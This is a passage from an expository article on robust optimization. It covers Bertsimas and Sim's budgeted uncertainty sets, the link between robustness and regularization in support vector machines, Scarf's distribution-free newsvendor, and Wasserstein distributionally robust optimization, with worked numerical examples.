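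The choice of set mattered more in an antenna problem with 40 rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring's signal, aiming for a nearly uniform signal in one range of directions and as little as possible elsewhere. Without errors in the weights, the ordinary design kept the unwanted signal to 0.018, on a scale where the wanted signal is about 1. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the unwanted signal was between 97 and 536. A design based on a box kept it to about 0.110 and one based on an ellipsoid to about 0.065, with or without these errors. Though built for errors of 0.1%, both designs also tolerated errors of 2%, except that the ellipsoidal one then missed its requirements for the wanted signal by up to 0.009.

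### A budget for each row

The ellipsoid's square root is a drawback when some decisions are all-or-nothing, because problems with integer variables are much easier to solve when everything else is linear. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore looked for a set that is less conservative than the box but keeps the counterpart linear. The "price" is the loss in the objective that a planner accepts in exchange for protection.

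Let J be the set of uncertain coefficients in a row and âⱼ the largest possible error in coefficient j. Bertsimas and Sim assume that at most Γ of these coefficients take their worst values, while the others stay nominal. (If Γ is not a whole number, one more coefficient moves part of the way.) For Γ = 0 this is the nominal problem, and for Γ = |J| it gives Soyster's full protection. For whole Γ, the safety margin β is the sum of the Γ largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ|. It is also the optimal value of a linear program:

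maximize Σⱼ âⱼ|xⱼ|zⱼ
subject to Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ Γ, 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1.

The planner's constraint ā·x + β ≤ b thus contains a maximization. To remove it, Bertsimas and Sim take the dual of this linear program, which has one price q for the budget and a price rⱼ for each limit zⱼ ≤ 1:

minimize Γq + Σⱼ rⱼ
subject to q + rⱼ ≥ âⱼ|xⱼ|, q ≥ 0, rⱼ ≥ 0.

The two optimal values are equal, and any prices that satisfy these inequalities give an upper bound on β. The original constraint therefore holds exactly when some such prices also satisfy

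ā·x + Γq + Σⱼ rⱼ ≤ b.

For example, if the values of âⱼ|xⱼ| are 5, 3 and 1 and Γ = 2, the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. The dual variables q = 3 and r = (2, 0, 0) give the same value, 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. Replacing |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ, where −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, makes the whole robust counterpart a linear program.

In the two-variable example with errors of up to 0.5, a budget of Γ = 1 in each row gives the plan (3, 2.5) and a profit of 14. With Γ = 1.5 the profit is 13.2, and with Γ = 2 it is 12.46, the same as Soyster's. The extra profit comes with a risk of violating a constraint if both coefficients in its row can be high together. If each coefficient is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability, the plan for Γ = 1 violates each constraint with probability 1/4, as does the plan for row discs.

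### How large a budget to set

Longer rows make better odds possible. Bertsimas and Sim assume that the errors are independent and symmetric around zero. Write ηⱼ for the error in coefficient j divided by its maximum, with the sign chosen so that positive values are harmful, and take Γ to be a whole number. A violation requires the total harmful error to exceed the sum of the Γ largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ|. Comparing each term with the smallest of these Γ values shows that a violation also requires Σⱼ γⱼηⱼ > Γ, for certain weights γⱼ between 0 and 1. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

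P(Σⱼ γⱼηⱼ ≥ Γ) ≤ exp(−tΓ) × E[exp(t Σⱼ γⱼηⱼ)] ≤ exp(|J|t²/2 − tΓ).

The last step uses independence to split the expectation into |J| factors, and symmetry to show that each is at most exp(t²/2). The best choice, t = Γ/|J|, gives

probability of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/(2|J|)).

A budget proportional to √|J| is therefore enough for any fixed level of risk. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound, which allows smaller budgets. To keep the probability of violating a given constraint below 1%, the planner needs the following values of Γ:

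| Uncertain coefficients in the row | Γ from the simple bound | Γ from the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 |

With 5 uncertain coefficients, the planner needs full protection, but with 2,000, a budget of about 5% of them is enough. The bounds apply to each constraint separately, so the risk that at least one constraint fails can be higher.

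Bertsimas and Sim tried the method on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable selection from 200 items of uncertain weight without exceeding a weight limit. Full protection reduced the total value from 5,592 to 5,283, or by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 reduced it by only 1.54% and kept the probability of exceeding the limit below 0.57%. The 0.57% figure comes from the sharper bound; the simple bound gives about 3.3% for the same budget.

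The method helped little in PILOT4, where full protection worsened the optimal value by 7.11%. No row has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, and even a row with 29 needs a budget of 13 or 14 for the sharper bound to guarantee a violation probability of at most 1%. In the constraint examined above, three coefficients also cause 84% of the worst-case error at the ordinary optimum, so a budget of 3 already requires most of the full margin.

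A budget and an ellipsoid have the same simple bound when Γ = Ω√|J|, but they can require quite different margins. With 100 uncertain coefficients, Ω = 3 corresponds to Γ = 30. If only one coefficient multiplies a nonzero variable, and its worst error adds 1 to the row, the budget requires a margin of 1 and the ellipsoid requires 3. If 30 coefficients can each add 1 and the others add nothing, the budget requires 30 and the ellipsoid requires 3 × √30 ≈ 16.4. Neither set is always less conservative, so the budget's lasting advantage is that it keeps the problem linear.

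## Support vector machines: Xu, Caramanis and Mannor

Bertsimas and Sim's budget limits how many coefficients in one row of a linear program can be wrong at once. A similar limit can apply to training data. The uncertain objects are then the inputs xᵢ, and an adversary adds a perturbation δᵢ to each of them after the learner has chosen w and b. For the hinge loss, the learner's problem is

min over w, b of max over (δ₁, …, δₙ) in N of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)).

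Each member of the uncertainty set N is a whole list of perturbations, one for each training point. Xu and colleagues proved that for many such sets this is the same problem as training a standard support vector machine, which minimizes

ε‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The term ε‖w‖* is a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Without one, a classifier can fit chance patterns in its training sample and do badly on new data. The penalty is usually said to help by restricting the learner to simpler classifiers. In the robust problem, it appears when we work out the adversary's maximum, without anyone having added it. Earlier robust classifiers did not reveal this link because they were built by adding protection to a machine that already had a regularizer. El Ghaoui and Lebret had found a similar link for least squares in 1997, and Bertsimas and Fertis independently found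 the one for linear classifiers in 2008.

### One constraint per point, or one sum

Textbooks often write the support vector machine with an extra variable ξᵢ for each training point. Leaving out the penalty, the problem is

minimize Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), ξᵢ ≥ 0.

At the optimum each ξᵢ equals the hinge loss of its point, so without uncertainty this formulation is equivalent to minimizing the summed loss. With uncertainty the two can differ. The learner fixes every ξᵢ before the adversary moves, so each ξᵢ must allow for the adversary using the whole shared budget on that point. Sharing the budget then has no effect, just as linking the uncertainty in different rows of a linear program has none. The shared budget restrains the adversary only when the adversary maximizes the summed loss.

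A box set is an uncertainty set in which each input can vary independently of the others. It has the form N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₙ, where Nᵢ contains the possible perturbations of input i and need not itself be a box. Xu and colleagues replaced such sets with ones that limit the perturbations jointly, which they defined in two stages.

An atomic set N₀ contains perturbations δ of a single input. It must include zero, and for every vector w, the largest value of w·δ over N₀ must be finite and equal to the largest value of −w·δ. Balls and ellipsoids centred at zero meet these conditions, but an asymmetric polytope may not.

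A sublinear aggregated set N contains lists of perturbations and satisfies two conditions:

- It includes every list in which one input moves by a member of N₀ and all the others stay where they are.
- Every list in it has the form (α₁δ₁, …, αₙδₙ), where each δᵢ is in N₀ and the shares αᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1.

The adversary can therefore spend the whole budget on any one input, and dividing it never makes the total larger. If N₀ is the ball of radius ε, the paper's three examples are

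1. all lists with Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,
2. all lists in which only one input moves, by at most ε,
3. all lists with Σᵢ √(ε‖δᵢ‖) ≤ ε.

The set with Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε is the largest that the definition allows for this ball, and the set in which only one input moves is the smallest. Under the square-root constraint, an adversary who divides the budget among several inputs can move them less in total than one who moves a single input. If two inputs move equally, each can move by only ε/4, for a total of ε/2.

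### The two bounds

The main theorem (Theorem 3 in the 2008 preprint and Proposition 4 in the published version) assumes that the data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier labels every training point correctly. It states that for every w and b,

worst summed loss over N = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ) + M,

where M is the largest value of w·δ over the atomic set N₀. The proof shows that the left-hand side is neither smaller nor larger than the right-hand side.

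1. Because the data are non-separable, some point has a margin of zero or less. Its hinge loss is 1 − margin, which rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. The adversary moves only this point, in the worst direction N₀ allows, and lowers its margin by M. The summed loss rises by M, so the worst case is at least the right-hand side. (If M is a least upper bound that no perturbation reaches, the adversary can come as close to it as we like.)
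2. In any list in N, the perturbation αᵢδᵢ lowers the margin of point i by at most αᵢM. A hinge loss never rises by more than its margin falls. The total rise is therefore at most (α₁ + … + αₙ)M = M, so the worst case is at most the right-hand side.

Because N₀ is symmetric, M is the same for both labels. For a ball of radius ε, the dual-norm identity gives M = ε‖w‖*, and the right-hand side is the objective of the regularized support vector machine. The two problems have the same objective value at every w and b, so they have the same solutions. All three example sets give the same support vector machine, although they allow quite different perturbations, because the adversary can always increase the loss most by perturbing a single misclassified point.

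Suppose that three training points have margins 2, 0.5 and −0.5, and that ‖w‖* = 1. The losses are then as follows.

| Uncertainty set | Losses of the three points in a worst case | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Shared total of 0.2 | 0, 0.5, 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Box of radius 0.2 | 0, 0.7, 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Shared total of 0.6 | 0, 0.5, 2.1 | 2.6 |

With a shared total of 0.6, the adversary could also reduce each of the two lower margins by 0.3, which gives the same sum of losses, 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. Moving the point with margin 2 would waste part of that total, because its loss stays at zero until its margin drops below 1.

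### Separable data

The lower bound requires a point where even an arbitrarily small attack can increase the loss, and any point with a margin of at most 1 works. If every margin exceeds 1, the adversary must use part of the budget reducing a margin to 1 before any loss appears.

Take two inputs on a line, 2 with label +1 and −2 with label −1, and let the adversary move them by a combined distance of at most ε = 0.5. For w = 1 and b = 0, both margins are 2. The adversary can lower one of them to 1.5, which causes no loss, so the worst summed loss is 0, while the regularized objective is 0.5.

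The solutions differ as well. The regularized machine has its minimum at w = 0.5 and b = 0, which puts the boundary halfway between the points, with both margins equal to 1 and an objective of 0.25. The robust problem has a minimum of zero, and any boundary more than 0.5 away from both points reaches it if w is large enough. With w = 10 and b = 9, for example, the boundary is at −0.9 and the margins are 29 and 11. The adversary can lower a margin by only 5, so the loss is still zero.

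The upper bound does not require the data to be non-separable, so on separable data the regularized objective is still at least as large as the worst loss. Minimizing it is then a conservative substitute for solving the robust problem.

### The box puts the norm inside each loss

Under a box of radius ε the adversary attacks every point separately, and the worst summed loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ + ε‖w‖*).

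The norm of w is now inside each hinge term instead of outside the sum, so it does not penalize points with large margins. In the example, only two of the three points contribute, and the loss rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Xu and colleagues call the box approach conservative because the smallest box that contains all lists of disturbances with a total of at most ε also contains lists with a total of nε, so the penalty can be up to n times as large. They add, citing Trafalis and Gilbert, that the ordinary regularized machine often performs better than a box-robust one when the disturbance is neutral noise. But the comparison of penalties depends on what one holds fixed. In the example, a box of radius 0.2 is more conservative than a shared total of 0.2, but less conservative than a shared total of 0.6, the most that three moves of 0.2 can add up to. A shared budget is milder only if the total disturbance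 is small compared with n times the largest single one.

### Choosing the penalty from the noise

The theorem turns a description of the noise into a regularizer. An ordinary norm penalty corresponds to perturbations that are equally likely to be harmful in every direction of the norm ball. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs taken under changing background light, where the brightness of each pixel can change a lot but all pixels change by nearly the same amount. Their atomic set limits the length of δ to c₁ and the part of δ that differs from pixel to pixel to a much smaller c₂.

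With two pixels, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1, the weights (1, 1) respond to overall brightness and have a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. The weights (1, −1) respond only to contrast and have a penalty of about 0.14. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty would be the same for both. The training problem is a conic quadratic program, as with ellipsoidal rows. *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extended the link between robustness and regularization to machines that predict structured outputs instead of a single label. An ellipsoidal set again gives a dual-norm penalty, and a polyhedral set gives a linear penalty on transformed weights. The robust machines did better than ordinary ones on real data whose distribution changed between training and testing.

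One way to set ε is to treat the perturbations as random. The goal is then to find the smallest l such that the summed hinge loss is at most l with probability at least 1 − η. This chance-constrained problem is generally intractable, but it can be bounded by setting ε to the 1 − η quantile of Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖, which can be estimated by simulation. With probability at least 1 − η, the perturbations then lie in the aggregated set, and the summed loss is at most the regularized objective. Training the ordinary support vector machine with this ε therefore minimizes an upper bound on l.

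Xu and colleagues write that a box would give a considerably more pessimistic bound. This is true if most points have small margins. Suppose that 100 inputs move by independent distances drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their total stays below about 57 with probability 99%, so limiting the total gives a penalty of about 57‖w‖*. A box that contains all 100 moves with the same probability needs a radius of almost 1, so it can add as much as about 100‖w‖* to the loss. However, if 70 of the points have margins above 1 + ‖w‖* and the other 30 have margins below 1, the box adds only about 30‖w‖* and gives the better bound. Both bounds assume that every perturbation points in the most harmful direction, which random noise in high dimensions hardly ever does.

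A learner who has only a prior distribution for the total disturbance can use the expected total as the penalty coefficient, because the penalty is linear in ε. If the total is 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, the coefficient is 0.4. Xu and colleagues propose this as an alternative to cross-validation, the usual practice of trying several penalties on held-out data. Their method avoids these trials but requires a prior.

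Most software penalizes λ‖w‖₂² instead of ε‖w‖₂. The two penalties give the same nonzero solution w when ε = 2λ‖w‖₂, which makes their slopes equal at w. A user who chooses λ therefore learns the corresponding budget ε only after training.

### Perturbations in feature space

Support vector machines can also draw curved boundaries by mapping each input x to a feature vector Φ(x) in a space of many, perhaps infinitely many, dimensions and using a linear classifier there. The algorithm requires only the kernel k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), not Φ(x) itself. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, here exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²).

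The theorem and its proof still hold if the adversary perturbs the feature vectors. The separability condition matters more in this setting because the Gaussian kernel makes any set of distinct training points separable. For separable points, the regularized objective is still an upper bound on the worst loss but may not equal it.

A real adversary changes inputs and not feature vectors. Xu and colleagues connected the two through the identity

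‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

For the Gaussian kernel, moving the input by 0.1 changes the feature vector by √(2 − 2exp(−0.01)) ≈ 0.141. A machine that withstands every feature perturbation of length 0.141 therefore withstands every input perturbation of length 0.1. In an appendix, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor went further and claimed that, for kernels that decrease with distance, the largest score an adversary can produce is the same whether it perturbs the input or the feature vector.

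This claim is false. *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi, 2013) gives a short counterexample. With the Gaussian kernel, every input's feature vector has length 1. If w = Φ(x), the score at x is 1, and no change to the input can raise it because the kernel never exceeds 1. But a feature perturbation of length 0.141 along w raises the score to 1.141. The proof wrongly assumes that the feature vectors of inputs come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space, when they all lie on a sphere. Nothing else in the original paper depends on the claim.

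The same example shows how cautious feature-space protection can be. Moving the input by 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.01, while the feature-space adversary lowers it by 0.141, about 14 times as much. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) nevertheless builds a training method on feature perturbations. It proves that the loss under these perturbations can serve as an upper bound on the loss under input perturbations, and derives a closed form for that bound.

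Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, point out that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor reported no experiments on robustness. Earlier tests by others had given mixed results. One found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, and another found that the robustness of Gaussian machines depends heavily on the smoothness of the kernel. When Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues ran their own tests on image data, kernel machines withstood attacks better than neural networks without adversarial training. In some cases their accuracy was 40 percentage points higher with many classes and 70 points higher with two. On some data sets they were nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks. These results are encouraging for kernel machines, but the models are too different for the comparison to show how much of the advantage is due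 to the penalty.

### A consistency proof by pairing points

A learning method is consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest possible one, the Bayes risk, as the training set grows. Steinwart (2002), in *Support Vector Machines Are Universally Consistent*, proved this for support vector machines with suitably chosen penalties and universal kernels, a class of rich kernels that includes the Gaussian. Xu and colleagues gave a new proof. It follows the outline of a later proof by Steinwart, but uses robustness where that proof relied on the complexity of the class of classifiers and the stability of the algorithm.

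In this setting, training and test points come independently from the same distribution, with no adversary. The proof treats the test points as perturbed copies of the training points. For a linear classifier and a bounded input space, the proof goes as follows.

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that two points in the same cell are at most ε apart, and use separate cells for the two labels.
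2. Draw n training points and n test points. When n is large, each cell contains nearly the same number of both. Pair each test point with a training point from its cell, as far as possible, and let γ be the fraction of test points left over. For any fixed ε, γ goes to zero as n grows.
3. A paired test point is a training point that has moved by at most ε, so its hinge loss exceeds that of its partner by at most ε‖w‖₂. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every error, and each unpaired point adds at most one error. Hence

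test error ≤ γ + ε‖w‖₂ + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ).

Apart from γ, the right-hand side is the regularized objective with a total budget of nε, divided by n. A similar bound holds for the hinge loss on test data. With a universal kernel that changes smoothly with the input, the error rate approaches the Bayes risk if ε falls slowly to zero as n grows.

### Robustness as an explanation of generalization

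Xu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the proof establishes robustness as "the reason" why regularized support vector machines generalize well, but the proof supports a weaker claim. Each test point may lie up to ε from its paired training point, so the perturbations form a box, and the proof does not use the equality between shared budgets and norm penalties. It uses only the fact that the regularized loss is an upper bound on the worst loss. Xu and colleagues say this themselves and note that the argument would work for many other losses and penalties. Steinwart had also shown by a different route that these machines generalize well, so a proof through robustness does not show that robustness is the cause.

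The paper's inequality is also far from practical. It bounds the probability that a fraction u or more of the points remain unpaired by 2^(T+1) exp(−nu²/8), where T is the number of cells and n is the number of training points. For inputs in a unit square and ε = 0.1, a grid needs 450 cells, counting both labels. To keep the unpaired fraction below 10% with probability 99%, the inequality then requires about 254,000 training points. For images with 784 pixels, the same ε requires more than 10^1,900 cells. The inequality does not account for the fact that real images occupy only a small part of that space. A later, more general bound by Xu and Mannor has the same difficulty. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) states this bound in the following form. The gap between training and test loss is at most proportional to the variation of the loss within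 a cell plus √(K/n), where K is the number of cells.

Separable data are a further problem for the explanation. In the example with inputs at 2 and −2, the robust problem allows a boundary at −0.9, and the penalty moves it to the middle. This result can still be described in terms of robustness, since the middle boundary withstands input moves of up to 2, more than any other boundary, while the one at −0.9 withstands only 1.1. But this is robustness to the largest possible radius, not to the fixed budget in the theorem.

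Xu and colleagues provide better evidence for their view with a kernel k(x, x′) that equals 1 if the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. A machine with this kernel can memorize its training points, but it gives every new input the same label, so its test error is 50% when both labels are equally common, whatever the penalty. The penalty still protects against small perturbations of the feature vectors, but any two different inputs have feature vectors √2 apart, so it does not protect against even the slightest change in an input. The penalty helps on new data only if the kernel maps similar inputs to similar feature vectors.

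If robustness were the reason for good generalization, one would expect methods that generalize to be robust. In a follow-up, *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), Xu and Mannor proved that generalization requires what they call weak robustness. This means that the loss on almost all fresh samples exceeds the training loss by no more than a vanishing amount, which is close to the definition of generalization and does not involve a ball around each input. Their stronger notion limits how much the loss can vary near the training points, and *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model may generalize well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust in this sense. Robustness within a fixed radius is not necessary either. If every input is 0.05 with label +1 or −0.05 with label −1, a learner who has seen one of each can classify all new data correctly,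 but no classifier can stay correct on both inputs if each can move by 0.1.

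## Uncertainty sets made of distributions

So far the adversary has chosen data, such as a row of coefficients or a list of perturbations. It can instead choose the probability distribution that the data come from. Herbert Scarf used this idea before Soyster's linear program, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), for a merchant who must buy stock before knowing the demand.

### Scarf's newsvendor

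A newsvendor buys q papers at a fixed cost each, sells as many as customers want at a fixed price, and throws the rest away. If the vendor knew the distribution of the demand D, the best order would be the quantity that demand stays within with probability

r = 1 − cost/price.

Scarf's vendor knows only the mean m and standard deviation σ of demand. The ambiguity set contains every distribution of nonnegative demand with this mean and standard deviation.

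The expected profit is price × (m − expected shortage) − cost × q, where the shortage is max(0, D − q). The adversary therefore makes the expected shortage as large as possible.

1. The shortage equals half of |D − q| + (D − q).
2. The mean of |D − q| is at most the square root of the mean of (D − q)², which is s = √(σ² + (q − m)²).
3. The expected shortage is therefore at most (s − (q − m))/2.

A demand that takes only the values q − s and q + s reaches this bound, because |D − q| is then always s. (If q − s is negative, a different formula applies.) Setting the derivative of the worst-case profit to zero gives Scarf's rule:

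q = m + (σ/2) × (2r − 1)/√(r(1 − r)).

Gallego and Moon gave a very compact proof of it in *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993). *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) points out that the order exceeds the mean when a missed sale costs more than an unsold copy.

In one of Scarf's examples, demand had a mean of 50 and a variance of 50. Suppose a newspaper costs $1 and sells for $5, so r = 0.8. The rule gives an order of 55.3. In the worst case, demand is 46.5 with probability 0.8 and 64.1 with probability 0.2, and the expected profit is $185.86, which is more than any other order guarantees. If demand is normally distributed, the best order is 56.0 and earns $190.10 on average, while Scarf's order earns $190.06.

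The protection costs more at extreme values of r. At r = 0.99, Scarf's rule gives an order of 84.8 papers, while the best order for normal demand is 66.4. When r is below σ²/(m² + σ²), the rule gives an order of zero. For example, if demand is exponential with mean and standard deviation 50, and r = 0.4, a vendor who knew the distribution would order 25.5 papers. A vendor following Scarf's rule would order none, because demand that is 0 or 100 with equal probability has the same mean and variance, and any order would lose money on average under that distribution.

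### What the mean and variance leave open

Few merchants face a demand with only two possible values. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, quote the objection of Wang, Glynn and Ye that such a worst case is often unrealistic, so a decision that guards against it may do poorly in likelier conditions. They reply that the order matters in practice, not the distribution behind it. The worst two-point distribution changes with q, but Scarf's order is also the ordinary quantile, at every r, of one fixed distribution. This is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom and its lower part moved to zero, and it has infinite variance. Scarf's order therefore suits a demand that is fairly likely to be very large, which explains the order of 84.8.

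Das and colleagues found in experiments that, when r was high, mixing a little heavy-tailed demand into an exponential or lognormal distribution was enough to make the robust order better than the one computed from the original distribution. This supports the rule for high-margin goods, but it does not help the vendor who orders nothing at r = 0.4. Changing the objective can also make the worst case less artificial. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) gives bad outcomes extra weight, and the resulting worst-case distributions may be continuous.

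Any ambiguity set defined only by moments, such as the mean and variance, has this problem, because very different distributions can share the same moments. More data do not remove it. Ten years of sales records would give Scarf's vendor better estimates of m and σ, but the set would still contain a two-point distribution that the records contradict. Kuhn and colleagues describe how this problem led researchers to ambiguity sets that contain all distributions within some distance of the observed data. A planner with more data can reduce this distance, called the radius.

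### Reweighting the data

One way to measure that distance is a φ-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. Ordinary training gives each of the n training points the weight 1/n. Let the adversary change these weights to vᵢ/n, where the vᵢ are nonnegative and average 1, subject to

(1/n) Σᵢ φ(vᵢ) ≤ ε,

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The choice φ(v) = v log v gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(v) = (v − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence.

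For the Pearson divergence and a small radius, the worst weights have a simple formula. The adversary raises the weight of each point in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the average, and the worst expected loss is

average loss + √ε × (standard deviation of the losses).

The three points with margins 2, 0.5 and −0.5 from the support vector machine example have hinge losses of 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which average 0.67. With ε = 0.25, the worst-case values of vᵢ are about 0.47, 0.87 and 1.67, and the expected loss rises to 0.98.

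This adversary cannot create new inputs, because every distribution in the ball is supported on the original n points. As Staib and Jegelka observe in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (2019), the ball therefore typically does not contain the distribution that produced those points. The worst-case training loss is then not automatically an upper bound on the loss for new data.

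In classification, reweighting can also fail to change the result. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) first considers a loss of 1 for each misclassified point and 0 for every other point. The adversary can then do no better than to raise the weights of all misclassified points equally, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate R. For the Pearson divergence, it is R + √(εR(1 − R)) until it reaches 1. With ε = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 31% and one of 15% becomes 40%. As long as the worst-case error rate stays below 100%, the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors is also the most robust one.

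In practice, training uses a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex substitute for the error count. Hu and colleagues proved a similar result for common surrogates, such as the hinge loss and cross-entropy, under strong assumptions: φ is differentiable, the training distribution is known exactly, and the classifier can be any measurable function. Robust training then has a solution that makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest possible error on that distribution.

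With finite data and a limited model, the two methods can give different classifiers. Hu and colleagues showed, for models with a single numerical output, that any stationary point of robust training (where the slope is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives outliers more influence. In their main experiments, with linear models and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5, robust training increased the ordinary test error on all eight data sets, including from 10.0% to 11.5% on MNIST and from 25.2% to 30.8% on a set of satellite images.

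Their remedy lets the adversary reweight only whole groups of points, such as all points with the same label. Two classifiers with the same overall error can have different errors within the groups, so the most accurate classifier may not be the most robust. On the Adult census data set, grouping by label reduced the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% when the label proportions could change, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On MNIST, the worst-case error fell only from 14.4% to 13.8%. The method requires the learner to know in advance which groups may become more or less common.

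### Moving the data

The distributions in a Wasserstein ball, which can be continuous or discrete, come from moving the training points, or parts of their probability mass, to new locations. They can therefore represent a blurred photograph or an altered digit, which changing the weights on the training points cannot do. A duality theorem reduces finding the worst case to n separate maximizations, one per training point, and a search over one number, even though the adversary can choose among infinitely many locations for every point.

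Write z for a data point (an input with its label), zᵢ for the training points and d for the distance between points. For a finite order p and a radius ε > 0, the theorem states that the worst expected loss over the Wasserstein ball equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λεᵖ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ] }.

The multiplier λ is a price for transport. Instead of obeying a shared budget, the adversary pays λ for each unit of distance raised to the power p, and each training point can look for its own best destination. ("Max" here includes a least upper bound that no z reaches.)

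The proof is short if we treat the worst expected loss as a function of the budget t. Let V(t) be that loss when the average of distanceᵖ is at most t. The ball of radius ε corresponds to t = εᵖ.

1. A transport plan spreads the mass 1/n at each zᵢ over new locations. For any plan within the budget, t minus the average of distanceᵖ is nonnegative, so adding λ times this difference to the expected loss cannot reduce it. The sum is λt plus the average of ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ over the moved mass.
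2. This average cannot exceed the one obtained by sending all the mass at each zᵢ to its best destination. Hence V(t) is at most the expression in braces, for every λ ≥ 0.
3. V never falls as t grows, and it is concave. To see this, take two plans and apply each to half of the mass at every point. The mixture has the average of their costs and the average of their losses.
4. A concave function lies below a straight line that touches it at t. Let λ be the slope of this line, so that V(u) ≤ V(t) + λ(u − t) for every budget u ≥ 0. Rearranged, V(t) ≥ λt + V(u) − λu for every u.
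5. The largest value of V(u) − λu is what an adversary can gain who may use any budget at the price λ. This adversary treats each point separately and gains the average in the formula. So for this λ, V(t) is also at least the expression in braces, and the two are equal.

(If V is infinite, both sides of the formula are infinite.) *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives this argument, and expresses steps 3 to 5 as two applications of the Legendre transform, the standard way to describe a concave function by its tangent lines.

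With finitely many training points, the learner can maximize at each point separately. If the ball is centred on a continuous distribution, step 5 requires exchanging a maximum with an integral. Zhang and colleagues proved that the formula holds for every positive radius exactly when this exchange is valid, which is a question of measurability. They also gave an example where the formula fails at radius zero. All the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Any positive radius lets the adversary move all the mass slightly and cause a loss of 1, so the formula gives 1 even at ε = 0, where the true value is 0.

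Earlier proofs needed more assumptions or longer arguments. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the formula for balls around a finite sample, with a norm as the distance and a loss made of concave pieces. Zhao and Guan allowed any continuous transport cost but required a bounded loss and a compact set of data. Blanchet and Murthy extended the result to general reference distributions, assuming that the loss and the cost are semicontinuous, which limits how they can jump. For costs that are powers of a distance, Gao and Kleywegt proved the formula without assuming that the loss is continuous, and constructed nearly worst-case distributions directly. The case p = ∞, which gives adversarial training, needs separate treatment.

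### The hinge loss at p = 1

Suppose that the adversary can move inputs anywhere in the space but cannot change labels, and let p = 1. For the hinge loss, each training point then has the subproblem

max over δ of [max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b)) − λ‖δ‖].

A move of length ‖δ‖ raises the hinge loss by at most ‖w‖* ‖δ‖. If λ ≥ ‖w‖*, moving never pays, and the maximum is the original hinge loss. If λ < ‖w‖*, the adversary can push the input ever further in the worst direction. Once the margin is below 1, each further unit of distance adds ‖w‖* to the loss and costs only λ, so the maximum is infinite. The best λ is therefore the smallest one that prevents this, λ = ‖w‖*, and the worst expected loss is

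(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ) + ε‖w‖*.

This is the objective of the regularized support vector machine, divided by n, with a total budget of nε. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor needed non-separable data to obtain it as a worst case. This derivation does not, because a Wasserstein adversary can split the probability mass of a training point.

Take the separable example again, with inputs 2 and −2, labels +1 and −1, w = 1 and b = 0. A total budget of 0.5 for the two points corresponds to ε = 0.25. An adversary who moves whole points causes no loss with this budget. Now let the adversary move only a fraction γ of the first point, by a distance of 0.5/γ. The average distance is still (γ/2) × (0.5/γ) = 0.25. For γ below 0.5, the moved part has a hinge loss of 0.5/γ − 1, so the average loss is

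(γ/2) × (0.5/γ − 1) = 0.25 − γ/2.

With γ = 0.1, the moved part travels 5 units and the loss is 0.2. With γ = 0.01, it travels 50 units and the loss is 0.245. As γ goes to zero, the loss approaches ε‖w‖* = 0.25, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. The Wasserstein adversary therefore also explains why the regularized machine produces the middle boundary, which moving whole points could not explain.

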